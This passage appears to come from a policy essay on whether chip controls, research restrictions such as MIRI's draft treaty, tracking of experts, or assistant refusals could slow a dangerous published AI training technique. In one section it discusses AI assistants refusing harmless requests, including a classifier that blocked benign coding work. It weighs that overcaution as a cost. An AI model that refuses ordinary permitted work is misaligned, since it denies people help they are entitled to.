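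The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study, and newer estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, guesses that the rate is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows what each rate would mean after three years. The last column assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, runs at half its peak speed.

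| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | about 975 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²³ | about 290 |
| Tenfold | 10²² | about 8 |
| Fiftyfold | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1, for about two days |

The same run would take about 7,800 H100s today. At Ho's central rate, it would fit on a single server in three years. Chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, which would cut the cost by a further factor of three over the same period.

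Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". His guess includes better training data and post-training, the training a model gets after its initial training on text, while the 2024 study covered only the initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its headline figure by weighting some levels of ability more heavily than others. An official choosing a threshold would do better to plan for several of these rates than to pick one.

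As finished models become cheaper to use, more people can run them, but this doesn't show how many could train a new one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance may fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. Much of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition. Excluding hardware gains, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the yearly fall for open-weight models at 3.22-fold. That is close to the figure for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, which requires someone to train a large model first.

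### Whether a technique helps people with few chips

The calculation above assumes that efficiency improves at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. The 2024 study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model and found that together these had reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by less than a factor of 10. With published estimates for other improvements included, the total was still below a factor of 100.

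The researchers found most of the missing gain in methods that help more as compute grows. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about one-twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 implies a gain of about 350-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct came from the transformer and a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data.

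This is encouraging for chip controls. Everyone could read the transformer paper, but companies with data centres got most of the benefit. For someone limited to 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

The evidence has large gaps, though. The biggest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 350-fold figure extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO and did not test the effect of training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran small-scale tests in which better data contributed more than better model design.

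*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but questions whether it is a law. The usual way to measure algorithmic progress treats capability as C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T both start at 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 100 lifts it to 1,000. In an extreme version of what Gundlach and colleagues found, C = min(A, T) × T. Raising A to 100 then leaves capability at 100 unless T rises too, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms.

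In that second world, chip controls would hold back even a brilliant published technique. But researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they kept getting larger ones. If governments restricted chips, more people would look for methods that work on small computers. We cannot tell from the historical record how many such methods exist.

### Chips and the next discovery

Controlling chips might also slow the discovery of better techniques, since researchers need compute for experiments. To see how much, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He estimated the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper, then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute.

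Very strict limits on computing power would have stopped only about half of the innovations, whether the cap was set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or at eight H100s. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 could now do in less than a day. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some still needed many chips for testing. For example, one method for spreading a model across GPUs used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

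Barnett counted only published successes. Failed experiments and later tests at full scale used more compute, so a cap might have stopped more than half of the innovations. But researchers under a cap would have used compute more efficiently. The compute behind new innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap that would have done little in 2017 could do more.

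*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute a larger role. In its model, halving compute growth also halves growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. The model is based on years when compute grew steadily, so nobody has tested it against a real cut. Even if it is right, progress could slow overall while small groups still make important discoveries, as Barnett found they can.

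### Restricting the research that follows

MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit both training and research (*Summary*, 2026). It is a draft that no government has adopted. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would take four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

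Falling compute requirements would undermine these limits. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, a run of 10²² operations could within three years match one that takes 10²⁵ today, and it would not need approval. At the threefold yearly rate the drafters use, that would take a little over six years.

The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Governments would classify this research as controlled or prohibited. They would monitor controlled research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. *Article IX*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, adds national agencies that would penalise violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The reporting channel could help someone who finds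 something dangerous and has not yet told anyone.

None of this would remove a technique that is already public. But the draft would restrict training runs above 10²² operations to a whitelist of approved methods, and officials could leave a dangerous technique off the list. Inspectors would then check that nobody used it in an approved training run. This is far more practical than finding every copy of a paper, because the inspectors would already be on site. The whitelist would not cover smaller runs, so it would be useless against a technique that works on a few chips.

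#### What a research ban would cost

A ban on teaching and publishing would seriously damage open science. Efficiency research also lets universities train models they could not otherwise afford and reduces the electricity AI uses. The version in Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader still, covering training methods designed for consumer hardware and improvements in the efficiency of "AI development, deployment, or use". It would probably cover much of the published work on GRPO.

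The head of the treaty's technical body could also change the definition of restricted research immediately, for 30 days, if waiting posed a security risk. A doctoral student might start a legal project in March and find it prohibited in April. Scientists would have good reason to avoid any work that came close to being restricted, and officials could use a vague definition to punish a critic or protect a favoured company.

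The drafters concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on chips alone would not stop AI from advancing through better algorithms. They would exempt work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. In response to concerns about authoritarian abuse, they argue that superintelligence could give unrivalled power to perhaps one to ten people, which would be worse than keeping registers of researchers and chips.

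That answer is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. It does little to justify such a register as a response to one harmful technique, because the register would outlast the emergency. The draft's technical case is also stronger than its political case, because the drafters acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

### Following the people who know how

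The know-how missing from published papers can be valuable. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that techniques specific to one developer can change the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to 61. It estimates that improvements shared across the industry reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 over the period it studied. Some of the private advantage must be in data and software, but some is in what employees know, and a government may be able to keep those employees from helping a rival.

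A government could use contracts to restrict how people share their expertise. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review, and the government took his profits from a book that it conceded contained no secrets. Governments could also use export law. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even when they rely only on their own experience. A similar rule could stop an engineer from helping a foreign laboratory make a published method work at scale.

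Neither tool affects someone who learned the method from the paper and signed nothing. Barnett considers a broader scheme in which governments keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. The MIRI treaty proposal argues that such a scheme is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Researchers could escape it by moving to a country that refuses to take part, and AI systems that do research themselves would make it far less useful.

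Such rules can still protect the unwritten part of a technique for a while, which matters most when the technique is difficult to use. But an engineer may lose the freedom to change jobs, and a foreign scientist may lose access to their own project, as critics of the NSA's proposed clearances fear. Officials running an interview programme would also learn who disagrees with government policy, so the programme would need strict limits on what they could ask and keep.

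### AI assistants that refuse to help

A company that runs a language model could train it to refuse requests to explain or code a dangerous technique, or use a classifier to block those requests. Unlike a takedown order, this would work against a reader who already has the paper, if the reader needs help.

AI assistants cannot easily restrict a general training method because it has many harmless uses. A student who asks for a GRPO program to teach a model algebra needs almost exactly the same code as someone training a model to give advice on viruses. If the assistant refuses both, it denies the student help with a harmless project. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 had a milder version of this problem when it blocked more harmless coding requests. Someone who is refused can also switch to an open-weight model, and retrain it if it refuses too.

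A better rule would target the dangerous purpose. The assistant could explain the method but refuse to prepare virus data or write a grader that rewards good advice on making a pathogen. This would probably stop some beginners, who depend most on an assistant, but a skilled group could split the task into innocent-looking pieces or do the work itself.

Refusals are also easy to abuse, because a user who gets an unhelpful answer may never learn that an official asked the company to block the topic. Companies could publish the categories they block, say when a government requested one, and give researchers a way to appeal. That would reveal roughly what the government fears, but it would help an attacker little when the technique is already public.

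### Using the delay to prepare

All of these measures can at best delay the technique's use, so their value depends on what people do in the meantime. For a code-breaking method, people would need to replace the weak encryption. For a method that helps beginners make a virus, governments could stockpile protective equipment, prepare to produce vaccines faster, and require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen their customers.

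People who favour this approach sometimes call it defensive acceleration, meaning heavy investment in technologies that protect more than they threaten. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about it because some weapons, particularly biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. The MIRI draft adds that defenders may win eventually but suffer badly first. For example, AI might one day help secure every power station against hackers, but it could learn to attack power stations before then.

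The second point supports delay as much as it counts against defence. If the danger is greatest in the months before the defences are ready, even an imperfect control on chips could be valuable then. Suppose an attacker can manage 10²³ operations and needs 10²⁵. If that gap shrinks tenfold each year, defenders have about two years. If it shrinks threefold, they have a little over four. Defenders have no time if the attacker can download a finished model.

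Publication helps defenders by letting them study the technique too. Most engineers can't test their repairs against an attack on encryption that is kept secret. But if a training method is published, vaccine researchers and security teams can examine its dangers openly while chip controls slow the people who want to exploit it. The controls have to exempt these defenders, who may need a lot of compute themselves, and someone has to decide who qualifies for the exemption.
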